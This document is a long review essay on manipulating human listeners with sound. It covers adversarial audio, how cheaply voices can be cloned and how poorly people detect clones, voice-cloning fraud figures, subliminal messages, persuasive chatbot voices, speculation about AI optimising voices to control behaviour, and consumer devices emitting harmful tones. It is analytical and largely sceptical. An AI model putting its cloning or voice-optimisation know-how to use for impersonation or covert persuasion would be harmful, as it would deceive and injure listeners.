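As of 2026, no one appears to have published an auditory counterpart to these experiments. The *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory* on the website gwern.net, which includes an entry from 2026, lists only one study of sound, by Guan and Valiant. The directory could easily have missed other work, but listening tests of audio attacks do not provide a counterpart either. Markert, a researcher at the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC, writes that people and machines are very rarely fooled at the same time.

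Alzantot and colleagues' listeners gave the attacker's target word for 0.6% of altered clips and another wrong answer for 9.4%. If all these mistakes had been spread evenly over the nine wrong words, the target would have been given for about 1.1% of clips. This rough comparison shows no sign that the perturbations pulled people towards the target, although some words are easier to confuse than others.

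These tests could have missed an effect as small as the one for images. The original word was clearly audible, and people named what they heard. In *SirenAttack*, they could also replay the clips as often as they liked. A more sensitive test, modelled on the work of Veerabadran and colleagues, would be to play listeners two altered versions of the same recording and ask which sounds more like "yes". Lepori and Firestone's work on garbled commands showed that asking people to choose between set answers can reveal understanding that transcription misses.

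There is no obvious reason why such an effect should exist only in vision. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, that makes mistakes on ordinary noisy inputs must also have adversarial examples when its inputs have many dimensions. People mishear speech in noise, so the argument should apply to hearing too. But it doesn't imply that people and recognisers share adversarial examples, and it provides no practical way to find the human ones.

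### Getting people to hear a chosen message

An ambiguous clip like "laurel" is of limited use to someone who wants to deceive an audience, because they can't choose the two words people might hear or know who will hear which. Chandra and colleagues suggest that if a politician's words happened to be polyperceivable, a light edit could change what many people heard. Nobody appears to have tried this with a real speech.

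There is stronger evidence that an attacker can shift what people hear, but only when the attack relies on more than a small change to clear speech. False lip movements do it by conflicting with the sound, and Bosker's introductory recording worked on a clip that was already ambiguous. The evidence so far that a faint, computed perturbation could do it in an ordinary recording comes from images.

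To convey a false message chosen in advance, an attacker would have to make most listeners hear that message in a recording of a different sentence that had changed very little. No published experiment appears to have achieved this. In the nearest result for a single word, 77% of listeners heard "bologna" as "morning" or something similar when it was played at 60% speed. But Chandra and colleagues discovered that alternative from people's answers rather than choosing it in advance, and slowing a word that much is not a small change. Extending the method to a sentence would be harder still, because the surrounding words help people recover the original. Guan and Valiant found that their effect was weaker in sentences than in single words.

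When a machine processes speech before it reaches the listener, an attacker may be able to fool the machine instead of the ear. Hearing aids and phone systems use speech enhancement, software that removes noise and makes speech clearer. Older enhancement methods could do little more than filter the sound, but newer neural networks can generate speech and so could produce words that nobody said. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) investigates whether a perturbation hidden by auditory masking can make such a network output a different sentence, chosen by the attacker, that still sounds clear.

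Speech translation gives attackers a similar opportunity, since many users cannot check the translation against the original. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes two ways to make a translation system output a meaning the attacker has chosen. One adds a perturbation to the speaker's words, and the other uses specially generated music that contains no speech.

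## Cloned voices used against listeners

A voice cloning program can imitate a person's voice saying things the person never said. Listeners fooled by the imitation hear every word correctly and are wrong only about who said it, so the attacker does not have to make them mishear a real recording.

### From a short sample to a voice

A cloning program needs a sample of a person's speech and the text to be spoken in that person's voice. Many programs first reduce the sample to a speaker vector. One network then produces a spectrogram from the vector and the text, and another turns the spectrogram into a waveform. Some newer programs use a codec to turn the sample into a series of tokens, and a network built like a language model continues the series with tokens for the new text. These networks have already learned from many speakers how text should sound and how voices differ, so the sample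 only has to supply what is particular to one person's voice.

A short sample is enough to clone a voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people from only the first two of each person's 32 recordings, using a service from the company ElevenLabs.

People recognise a voice by features such as its pitch, accent, rhythm and the resonances of the mouth and throat. A clone copies these features, so the attacker doesn't need to add a perturbation and hide it from listeners.

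### Taking a clone for the person

Barrington and colleagues first tested whether listeners would accept a clone as the person it imitated. The 304 participants heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were synthetic. They used a speaker-comparison network to find similar-sounding voices for the pairs with two different people.

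| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |
| A real clip and a clone of someone else | 3.6% |

The clones were a little less convincing than the real voices. 26.6% of participants accepted every clone, while 58.6% accepted every pair of real clips from one person. The low figures in the last two rows show that listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

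All the voices in the study belonged to strangers. A mother knows her son's voice in many moods and might notice a clone that a stranger would accept. But she would hear it over a telephone line, which limits sound quality, and perhaps in a call designed to frighten her. The study does not show whether her familiarity with the voice would matter more than these conditions.

### Telling real voices from synthetic ones

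In a second study, Barrington and colleagues told 300 other people that some voices were synthetic, played them examples, and asked them to judge single clips. These participants correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found clones even harder to detect. They ran two experiments with 50 listeners each and 80 voices, half of them real. In one experiment, the artificial voices were generic ones created with ElevenLabs' software. In the other, they were clones of the real speakers, each made from about four minutes of speech. Listeners judged 41% of the generic voices and 58% of the clones to be human.

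How real a voice seems depends partly on the other voices people hear with it. Both experiments used the same real recordings, but listeners judged 81% of them to be human when the other voices were generic and 62% when the others were clones. In a third experiment, which mixed all three kinds, listeners judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human.

Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all the clips and replaced synthetic clips that had audible faults. A fraudster could clean up a prepared message in the same way, but the cleaning may also have removed signs that the real speakers were human. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, every participant correctly classified six clips, all of them real, which contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um".

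*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest study, gives a more reassuring figure for fakes. It collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people through an online game. Players heard one clip at a time and could replay it as often as they liked. They chose "real" or "fake" and then saw the answer. Half the clips were real, and the rest came from 138 speech synthesis and voice conversion systems, with the harder ones appearing more often.

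Müller and Choong compared the results with those from an earlier version of the game, which Müller, Pizzi and Williams ran with 472 players and 13 systems (*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, 2021). Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% in the first survey to 71.2% in the second, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

One study suggests that people can barely tell a clone from a real voice, and another that they still catch seven fakes in ten. These results seem to conflict, but a percentage of correct answers depends both on how well people can tell the two kinds of voice apart (sensitivity) and on how readily they answer "fake" (bias). Someone who answers "fake" every time catches every clone, even if they can't tell the voices apart.

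Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two with a pair of numbers:

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$$c=-\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\big]$$

*H* is the share of real voices that listeners judge real, and *F* is the share of fakes they judge real. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The first result, d-prime, is zero when listeners cannot tell real from fake. The second, *c*, is positive when they lean towards "fake" and negative when they lean towards "real".

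For the clones in Lavan and colleagues' second experiment, *H* is 0.62 and *F* is 0.58, so d-prime is 0.306 − 0.202, or about 0.10. In the 2021 game, players judged 72.7% of real clips and 27.1% of fakes to be real, which gives a d-prime of 0.604 + 0.610, or 1.21. The same calculation for 2026 gives 0.361 + 0.559, or 0.92.

The table applies it to each study's overall rates. One of those studies, *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), tested synthetic copies of one English speaker's voice and one Mandarin speaker's.

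| Test | Real judged real | Fakes judged real | d-prime | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2021 game | 72.7% | 27.1% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Mai and colleagues | 67.8% | 27.0% | 1.07 | +0.08 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 81% | 41% | 1.11 | −0.33 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 67.4% | 39.2% | 0.73 | −0.09 |
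| Müller and Choong, all systems | 64.1% | 28.8% | 0.92 | +0.10 |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 64.1% | 38.7% | 0.65 | −0.04 |

The results conflict much less for similar fakes. Many of the 138 systems in the 2026 game were older or weaker designs. For the commercial ones, d-prime was 0.65, close to the 0.73 for Barrington and colleagues' commercial clones. The clones in Lavan and colleagues' study were even harder to detect, probably because the researchers cleaned the clips and used only single sentences read aloud.

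The calculation is rough because it treats all listeners as one person and assumes that real and fake voices produce equally variable impressions. Pooling people with different biases also tends to make d-prime too low. Lavan and colleagues calculated d-prime for each listener and got an average of 1.30 for generic voices, compared with 1.11 from the pooled rates. For clones, both methods give 0.10.

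### Do people trust real recordings less?

Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. Their results support only the first claim. If players in 2026 had been more suspicious than those in 2021 but equally sensitive, their 64.1% accuracy on real clips should have come with about 80% on fakes. They scored 71.2%, so they were also worse at telling the two apart, as one would expect when the fakes have improved.

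The comparison between the two years has other problems. The real clips in 2021 came from one collection, while those in 2026 came from three others, and some of these may sound odder. The 2021 analysis left out anyone who had played fewer than ten rounds, but the 2026 analysis kept people who had played only five. The baseline is uncertain, because the 2021 paper put human accuracy at 80% in one passage and the later paper gives 72.8% for the same game. Müller also works for Resemble AI, whose synthetic voices were in the test.

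Even if suspicion did rise, the game itself might have caused it. In Lavan and colleagues' experiments, real recordings seemed much less human once the fakes around them improved, although listeners' general attitudes hadn't changed. Mai and colleagues suspected that their instructions had made listeners sceptical by mentioning deepfakes. People answering ordinary phone calls don't expect half of all callers to be synthetic.

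The evidence shows that people who are looking for good fakes will reject many real voices. It does not yet show how often people doubt recordings in daily life. But juries and newsrooms do look for fakes when someone disputes a recording, and if they reject a real one, they add to the liar's dividend.

### A cloned president

In January 2024, Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the coming New Hampshire primary. By one estimate, the call reached tens of thousands of them. According to Barrington and colleagues, a magician had made the 40-second message for $150 with ElevenLabs, which offered cloning from $5 a month.

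Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he had wanted to show the need for rules on AI. He was fined $6 million, and the telephone company that transmitted the calls was fined $1 million. New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

The case shows how cheaply one person could imitate a voice that almost everyone knew and send it to a large audience. The number of calls does not measure how many people believed the message or stayed home because of it.

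### What the fraud figures cover

Fraud against individuals is harder to document, because victims rarely have a recording. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center and is the first edition with a section on AI. Of about a million complaints in 2025, 22,364 mentioned AI. These complainants lost about $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

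| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | All losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Fraud through business email | 135 | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19 million | $2.1 billion |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | 626 | $19 million | $929 million |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $13 million | $363 million |
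| Impersonating officials | 260 | $7 million | $798 million |

The best-known use of voice cloning is the distress call, in which a relative seems to be in trouble and to need money at once. The FBI puts losses from these scams at just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of total AI-related losses. It discusses them under romance and other abuse of trust, but does not make clear whether that category's $19 million includes the $5 million.

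The $5 million is a poor measure of the harm from voice cloning. Some distress callers may be skilled actors using their own voices, and a frightened victim on a bad line could hardly tell the difference. Cloned voices also appear in other categories. The FBI describes criminals who imitate executives to request payments, and investment schemes that use synthetic videos and voices of celebrities, but its figures do not separate cloned voices from written messages, fake profiles or other uses of AI.

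The FBI applies the AI label when a complaint refers to AI, so its figures can leave out victims who never suspected a clone and include some who wrongly suspected one. The listening studies suggest that people often make both mistakes. The published figures by type of crime add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, well short of the totals.

The FBI infers from the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses that many victims do not realise how much AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most of these schemes used little AI.

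AARP, an American organisation for older people, notes that victims often do not report fraud, which adds to the uncertainty. A few large cases can also dominate a year's total. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 case in which a company lost $25 million after a video call with deepfakes. That is nearly as much as the FBI's 2025 total for AI-related losses from business email fraud.

People aged 60 and over accounted for 39% of the AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of all reported losses, so the AI figure doesn't show that they are easier to fool with synthetic media. Barrington and colleagues found no clear effect of a listener's age on detecting clones, although older players did worse in the 2021 game. Older people's larger losses could reflect larger savings.

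Reported losses from distress calls are small next to those from investment fraud, which made up most of the AI-related losses. The figures cannot show how much money people lost to cloned voices, or whether the amount is growing, because the FBI did not record AI as a category in earlier years.

### Training listeners

Practice helps a little. In the 2026 game, players averaged 67.0% accuracy in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds reached 71.0%. Accuracy stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Some of the gain may come from weaker players quitting, since only 136 people were still playing by round 50. Players were also told the correct answer after every clip, feedback that people don't get after a real phone call.

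Teaching people to listen for particular flaws is risky. Many of Barrington and colleagues' participants relied on background noise, but its average level did not affect how well they did. The worst performers relied on breathing as much as on inflection. A cue that exposes one voice-cloning program can also disappear in its next version.

General warnings mostly change bias. If a warning made listeners suspicious enough to reject 90% of clones like those in Lavan and colleagues' experiment, then with a d-prime of 0.10 they would also reject about 88% of real voices. With the 2026 game's average d-prime of 0.92, they would reject about 64%. At either rate, a family that followed the warning would hang up on most real emergency calls from relatives.

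Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping the caller talking with open-ended questions. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted ones and 83.3% for clips that combined the two. However, the unscripted clips tended to be longer, and the study could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. It also used recordings, so it did not test live callers who could answer questions through voice-changing software. A question that only the real person could answer may be more useful.

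### Checking the caller another way

A listener can avoid having to judge the voice by hanging up and calling back on a number they already have for the relative, bank or colleague. The number on the screen does not confirm who is calling, because callers can disguise it. Calling back is less useful when the relative does not answer, and a fraudster can exploit this by claiming that the relative's phone is lost or broken. A second relative or a colleague may then be able to confirm where the person is.

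A family code word works like a password. It is free, and cloning a relative's voice, even perfectly, does not reveal it. But a real relative in trouble may forget the word, and a listener who makes an exception for a crying child loses the protection. The word also works only if a stranger could not find it on social media and nobody says it first to prompt the caller.

Both methods are sounder in principle than listening harder, because their success does not depend on how good clones become. But someone has to use them under pressure. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI advises people to "Take a Beat" before sending money or personal information. A firm can enforce this pause by forbidding payments based on a call alone, so that an employee does not have to challenge a voice that sounds like the boss.

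### Labels and rules

A cloning service can add a watermark to its audio, a faint pattern that software can detect but people can't hear. A phone that detects the watermark could warn its owner that the voice is synthetic. Barrington and colleagues point out that fraudsters would move to services that don't add watermarks. A watermark would also have to survive telephone compression, and people might start to treat any voice without a warning as real. Software that looks for signs of synthesis wouldn't need the service's cooperation, but running it on every call would raise privacy problems and produce false alarms.

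The law can require honest users to identify synthetic speech. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes. In the United States, automated calls with an artificial voice generally need the recipient's prior consent, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that cloned voices count as artificial.

Such rules do little to deter someone who is already committing fraud, especially from abroad, but they have more effect on companies with a business to lose. The Commission based both fines over the New Hampshire calls on caller identification rules, not on the cloned voice. Telephone companies can check where a call comes from without deciding whether the voice is real, so relying on them is more practical than relying on listeners to recognize a cloned voice.

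## Hidden messages and persuasive voices

A cloned voice gives the listener a false reason to act, such as a relative in trouble. Some people claim that sound can also change behaviour without giving a reason, through messages too faint or scrambled to notice. Newer worries are that a pleasant synthetic voice makes people trust a machine too much, and that software could learn which sounds influence people most.

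### Messages below awareness

"Subliminal" means below the threshold of awareness, and Vokey's textbook chapter *Subliminal Messages* describes two such thresholds. At the subjective threshold, people believe they are only guessing. At the lower, objective threshold, their guesses are no better than chance. Between the two, people can guess correctly more often than chance without knowing why. Vokey finds no good evidence that a message below the objective threshold has any effect.

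Subliminal self-help tapes became a large business. National Academies' *Subliminal Self-Help* describes a cassette on which listeners hear only surf and gulls. Its brochure says the tape repeats statements such as "I am a secure person" hundreds of times an hour under the waves. Attacks on recognisers also use masking, but they work because the machine detects sounds that people can't hear. A message meant for a person has to be picked up by the ear, and Vokey puts the messages on such tapes well below the objective threshold.

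In 1991, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and three colleagues published *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*. Their 237 participants wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem and used commercial tapes for a month as the manufacturers recommended. The researchers varied the labels independently of the contents, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa.

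Neither kind of tape had its claimed effect. Memory and self-esteem improved somewhat in all groups. The researchers call this a placebo effect, though swapping labels can't rule out other causes, such as practice on the tests. More than a third of participants also had the illusion of improving in whatever the label promised. *Subliminal Messages for Increasing Self-Esteem*, a later study comparing subliminal tapes with music alone, also has "placebo effect" in its title.

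Expectation also played a part in a 1958 Canadian television test, which Vokey recounts. The broadcaster flashed "Call Now" 352 times during a programme, and nobody called. Viewers had heard of a cinema experiment that supposedly increased popcorn and Coke sales, though its promoter later admitted he had made the experiment up. Of the roughly 500 viewers who wrote in to guess the message, almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty.

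### Speech played backwards

In the early 1980s, some American preachers claimed that rock records contained satanic messages recorded backwards, and that these messages influenced people who played the records normally. Vokey and Read tested the idea in *Subliminal Messages* (1985) by playing reversed speech, without music, to 65 students.

| Judgement about reversed speech | Correct | Expected from guessing |
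|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker male or female? | 98.9% | 50% |
| Do two passages have the same male speaker? | 78.5% | 50% |
| Is the language English, French or German? | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Did the sentence contain this word? | 55.8% | 50% |
| Is it a question or a statement? | 52.1% | 50% |
| Do two sentences have the same meaning? | 44.8% | 50% |
| Does the sentence make sense? | 45.2% | 50% |
| Is it a nursery rhyme, Christian, satanic, pornographic or an advertisement? | 19.4% | 20% |

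Students could judge the voice well but hardly anything about the meaning. Vokey and Read conclude that listeners did not understand the messages at any level, conscious or not. However, two scores were significantly below chance, which guessing alone would not explain. In one of these tasks, sentences with the same meaning differed in grammar and therefore in sound, so students who judged by sound would have called them different. This may explain the low score on that task, but not the other one.

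Vokey and Read also looked for an effect on behaviour. They played sentences such as "A saxophone is a reed instrument" backwards, then read out a list of words for the students to spell. Earlier research had shown that people who hear such a sentence forwards are more likely to write "reed" than "read", even when they don't recognise the word as one they heard. The reversed sentences had no effect on the students' spelling.

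Listeners sometimes hear phrases in reversed speech. Vokey and Read played a reading of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" backwards and found a stretch that sounded like "I saw Satan". When students were told which phrases to listen for, they agreed with Vokey and Read about which passage contained each one 84.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Near the end, 83.1% of students heard a newly suggested phrase, although most of them (81.5%) had not noticed it in five earlier playings. The suggestion therefore helped people find words in ambiguous sound, which is a change in perception rather than behavior.

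### Priming and lasting control

Some subliminal effects are real. In priming, one stimulus changes how a person responds to the next. Greenwald found a reliable way to produce this effect with words shown too briefly for people to notice, according to the University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996). Greenwald described unconscious cognition as "a pretty dumb but fast processor". The effect appeared only when the second stimulus followed within a tenth of a second and participants had to respond quickly.

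An article in Skeptical Inquirer (1999) likewise separates well-supported laboratory methods from self-help tapes and backward messages, which research has shown to be ineffective. The laboratory effect biases a response the person is already making. To make someone buy a product or lose weight, a message would have to affect a later decision, compete with the person's other reasons and still have an effect after the person reconsiders. The spelling experiments show that speech can influence people after they have forgotten hearing it, but only if it was played forwards.

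### The European ban

The European Union has banned some subliminal and manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces, sets several conditions that all have to hold:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
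2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A hidden message that has no effect does not seem to meet the third condition, whatever its maker intended. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the law's ban covers even subliminal techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist.

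The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, which for a company can reach €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation, and it mentions unlabelled deepfakes as a possible deceptive technique.

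The third condition may be hard to prove, since nobody can observe what one person would have done without the technique. For a large group, a company's experiments could provide the comparison if it had tried different voices on randomly chosen users.

### Voices people can hear

People can consciously hear an audible voice, so it has a better chance of influencing them than a hidden message does. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled trial covered here. The team, from MIT and ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. Participants had to hold a conversation of at least five minutes every day for 28 days.

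*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the outcomes the researchers chose in advance: loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. The table gives differences from the text group after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. Negative numbers are favourable.

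| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

These differences are statistically significant but small, whether they represent points on the four- and five-point scales or standard deviations. Because they are adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, they also leave out any harm that a voice causes by keeping people talking. People in the voice groups spent longer with the chatbot, and longer use was associated with more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with people.

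The link with time also does not show that long conversations make people lonely, because the researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Loneliness fell slightly on average during the trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain the fall.

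The trial also could not separate the effect of a voice's sound from the effect of its words, because the instructions that made a voice neutral or engaging also changed what the chatbot said. Automatic classifiers labelled 47% of its text replies as empathetic, compared with 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral one. Participants also disclosed more about themselves in text. Fang and colleagues suggest this may be because typing is more private in public places.

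In an exploratory analysis, participants ended up lonelier (0.17) and more dependent (0.16) when the voice was of the opposite gender. These differences are larger than any in the table, and the researchers assigned male-sounding and female-sounding voices at random. But they examined many characteristics, so a few such results could arise by chance.

Participants received $100 and spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, barely more than the task required. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who seek out a companion and talk to it for hours.

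### Trust and obedience

The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) reports a survey of 277 voice assistant users. Those who found an assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. The survey found no direct link between how humanlike an assistant seemed and how much risk users saw.

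A survey cannot fully support the headline. This one did not assign participants more or less humanlike assistants, and people who already like their assistants may describe them as both humanlike and safe. It also measured how risky the assistants seemed, not whether users did anything unsafe.

People do not always follow the advice of the voice they prefer. Rambler's *Неожиданный эффект* ("Unexpected effect"), a Russian news report, describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni at Georgia Tech. In one, participants faced moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them, and heard advice from a voice assistant. They preferred the humanlike voice but followed the robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni suspected that people consider machines more objective than humans. The humanlike agent was also less effective in her other experiments, one of which used a simulated self-driving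 car.

A chatbot's conversational style can also increase people's trust in it, even when its information is badly wrong, according to a Penn State study reported in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). That study varied how the chatbot conversed, so it is not evidence about the sound of a voice. To measure persuasion by voice, researchers would need to present the same words as text, in a flat voice and in an expressive voice, and record what people then did. Neither of these 2026 studies made that comparison.

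### The case for optimised control

Designers created all these voices by guessing what people would like. Some researchers fear that software could do far better by generating sounds and learning from listeners' reactions. They argue that the brain is a network of neurons, and that artificial networks have adversarial inputs that give an attacker precise control over their outputs. If people have such inputs too, the software might find them.

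In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called targeted manipulation of people one of his biggest fears about AI. He described how an algorithm that only rearranged existing posts kept him scrolling through Twitter for two hours. He said "I wouldn't stand a chance" against video, audio and text generated live for his particular brain. He presented the experiments with faintly altered images as evidence that people share some of the weaknesses of artificial networks.

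Those experiments support the claim that people are vulnerable to some adversarial inputs, at least in vision, but not that such inputs can control what people do. Finding a picture slightly more cat-like doesn't give a person a new goal. To change a person's actions, an input would also have to overcome memory, habit and other people's advice, none of which a picture classifier has.

### Searching without a gradient

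Nobody can compute a gradient through a living brain, so a system would have to try sounds and watch how people respond. FakeBob attacked speaker verifiers in a similar way, but the verifiers returned exact scores and did not change between queries, whereas people react inconsistently, get bored and remember earlier sounds.

A rough calculation shows how much the noise matters. Suppose one version of a voice leads people to accept an offer 52% of the time, and the system needs to distinguish this from 50%. After *n* reactions, the standard error of the measured share is about

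$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{n}}$$

It takes 2,500 reactions to reduce this error to one percentage point, half the difference the system needs to detect. At one reaction every ten seconds, a single listener would need about seven hours. A search of 2,000 queries, about what FakeBob needed against one verifier, would take five million reactions at 2,500 per query. A good search can use noisier measurements, and larger effects need far fewer reactions (about 100 for a ten-point difference). Still, a fine-grained search on one person looks impractical.

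A service with millions of users could collect enough reactions, but pooling them would show what works on the average listener. People differ even in which word they hear in the "laurel" clip. The service could sort listeners into types and then adjust to each person using a little individual data, much as recommendation systems do. This makes personalised influence plausible, though much less precise than an attack on a network whose parameters are all known.

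The alternative is to optimise sounds on artificial networks and hope they transfer to people. Sceptics reply that adversarial examples that transfer widely tend to seem reasonable to people, because they depend on features that any good perceiver uses. Feather and colleagues' synthetic sounds fit this view, since people and other networks tended to recognise the same ones. If the pattern extends from recognition to persuasion, the sounds most likely to influence many people would be ones such as a warm voice, a good tune or a convincing argument, rather than strange noise.

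Cults and hypnosis, which defenders of the worry can cite as proof that people are open to strong control, don't resemble a short signal that takes over its listener. A cult controls much of what its members see and hear for months, and responds to what they do. Hypnosis requires someone who understands the instructions and is willing to follow them, and it wears off. Both more closely resemble a companion that talks to someone for hours every day and adjusts to their reactions, as does Sohl-Dickstein's example of scrolling. Sceptics can accept that such a companion is dangerous and still regard it as ordinary persuasion with more data and time.

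### An experiment to separate the two views

Researchers could keep a script the same while software adjusts the pitch, timing and tone of a synthetic voice to get consenting listeners to do something small and harmless, such as choosing one of two equally good charities for a donation. One comparison group would hear a skilled actor, and another would hear a voice optimised for the opposite choice. As with the swapped labels on the self-help tapes, no participant would know which version they had. The researchers would then test the voices on new listeners and ask them to choose again a week later.

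If Sohl-Dickstein's fear is justified, the effect should keep growing as the software learns from more reactions, and go well beyond the actor's. Voices tuned to one person should work much better on that person than on others. The strongest evidence would be an effect that persists when listeners don't understand the language, or when they know exactly what the voice is meant to make them do. If the sceptics are right, the gains should level off near the actor's performance, depend on listeners understanding the words, and mostly disappear within the week.

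## Sound that harms the body

Loud sound can injure people even if they pay no attention to it, unlike a persuasive voice, which works only if someone listens and responds. The damage comes from the sound's energy, which overworks the hair cells of the cochlea, and in humans these cells don't grow back when they die.

### How much sound is too much

The harm depends on the sound's level, duration and frequency. For workplaces, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends at most eight hours a day at 85 dBA, a decibel scale adjusted to the sensitivity of the ear. CDC's *Understanding Noise Exposure Limits* explains the rule for louder sound, which halves the time for every 3 dB. At a level of *L* dBA, the permitted time is

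$$T=\frac{8\ \text{hours}}{2^{(L-85)/3}}$$

The allowed exposure time halves with each 3 dB increase, falling from eight hours at 85 dBA to 15 minutes at 100 dBA. An increase of 3 dB almost exactly doubles the sound energy received each second, so the rule allows the same total energy each day whatever the sound level.

NIOSH estimates that 40 years of work at its limit of 85 dBA still adds 8 percentage points to a worker's risk of hearing loss, compared with 25 at 90 dBA. US law is less strict. It permits an hour a day at 105 dBA, while NIOSH recommends less than five minutes, according to AudiologyOnline's *NIOSH and OSHA permissible noise*. For sudden sounds, a professional body's guideline sets a peak limit of 140 dB, however short the exposure.

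The rule works poorly for very low and very high frequencies because dBA uses A-weighting, an adjustment that underestimates both. A-weighting subtracts 26.2 dB from sound around 63 Hz, so a 100 dB SPL hum at that frequency counts as only 73.8 dBA, and the rule would allow it all day. The subtraction makes sense for loudness, since people hear low frequencies poorly, but a sound that is hard to hear may still have other effects.

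*On the Feasibility of Acoustic Attacks Using Commodity Smart Devices* (Wixey, Johnson and De Cristofaro, 2020) reviews the evidence on how high- and low-frequency sound affects people. Researchers have linked high-frequency sound to temporary hearing loss, ringing in the ears, nausea, headaches and fatigue. They have found permanent hearing loss only where people were also exposed to loud sound at lower frequencies. The most common response to low-frequency sound is annoyance, but some studies also report headaches and worse performance on tasks, even at 40 to 45 dBA.

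Much of this evidence is weak. Reports often omit how loud the sound was or how long it lasted, and laboratories have failed to reproduce many of the effects. One possible reason is that ethics rules keep sound levels in laboratories low. Another is the nocebo effect, in which people feel ill because they expect to. Guidelines for high frequencies exist, but many are based on small samples of adult men at work and offer little guidance for children or the general public.

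### Consumer devices as a source

Wixey and colleagues examined whether software could make ordinary devices play high or low tones loudly enough to exceed such guidelines. They tested ten set-ups in a chamber that absorbs echoes, using tones of 17, 19 and 21 kHz and of 60, 80 and 100 Hz. Each tone played for ten minutes at full volume. The sound meter was one metre away, or one centimetre for the headphones.

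They compared the high-frequency results with the average of published exposure limits. They found no comparable safety limits for low frequencies, so they used a curve for judging when noise disturbs people. The table shows the three high tones in decibels and the 100 Hz tone in dBA.

| Set-up | 17 kHz | 19 kHz | 21 kHz | 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guideline* | *83.9* | *96.9* | *96.9* | *38* |
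| Smart speaker | 86.0 | 35.2 | 43.8 | 71.6 |
| Headphones | 87.5 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 40.2 |
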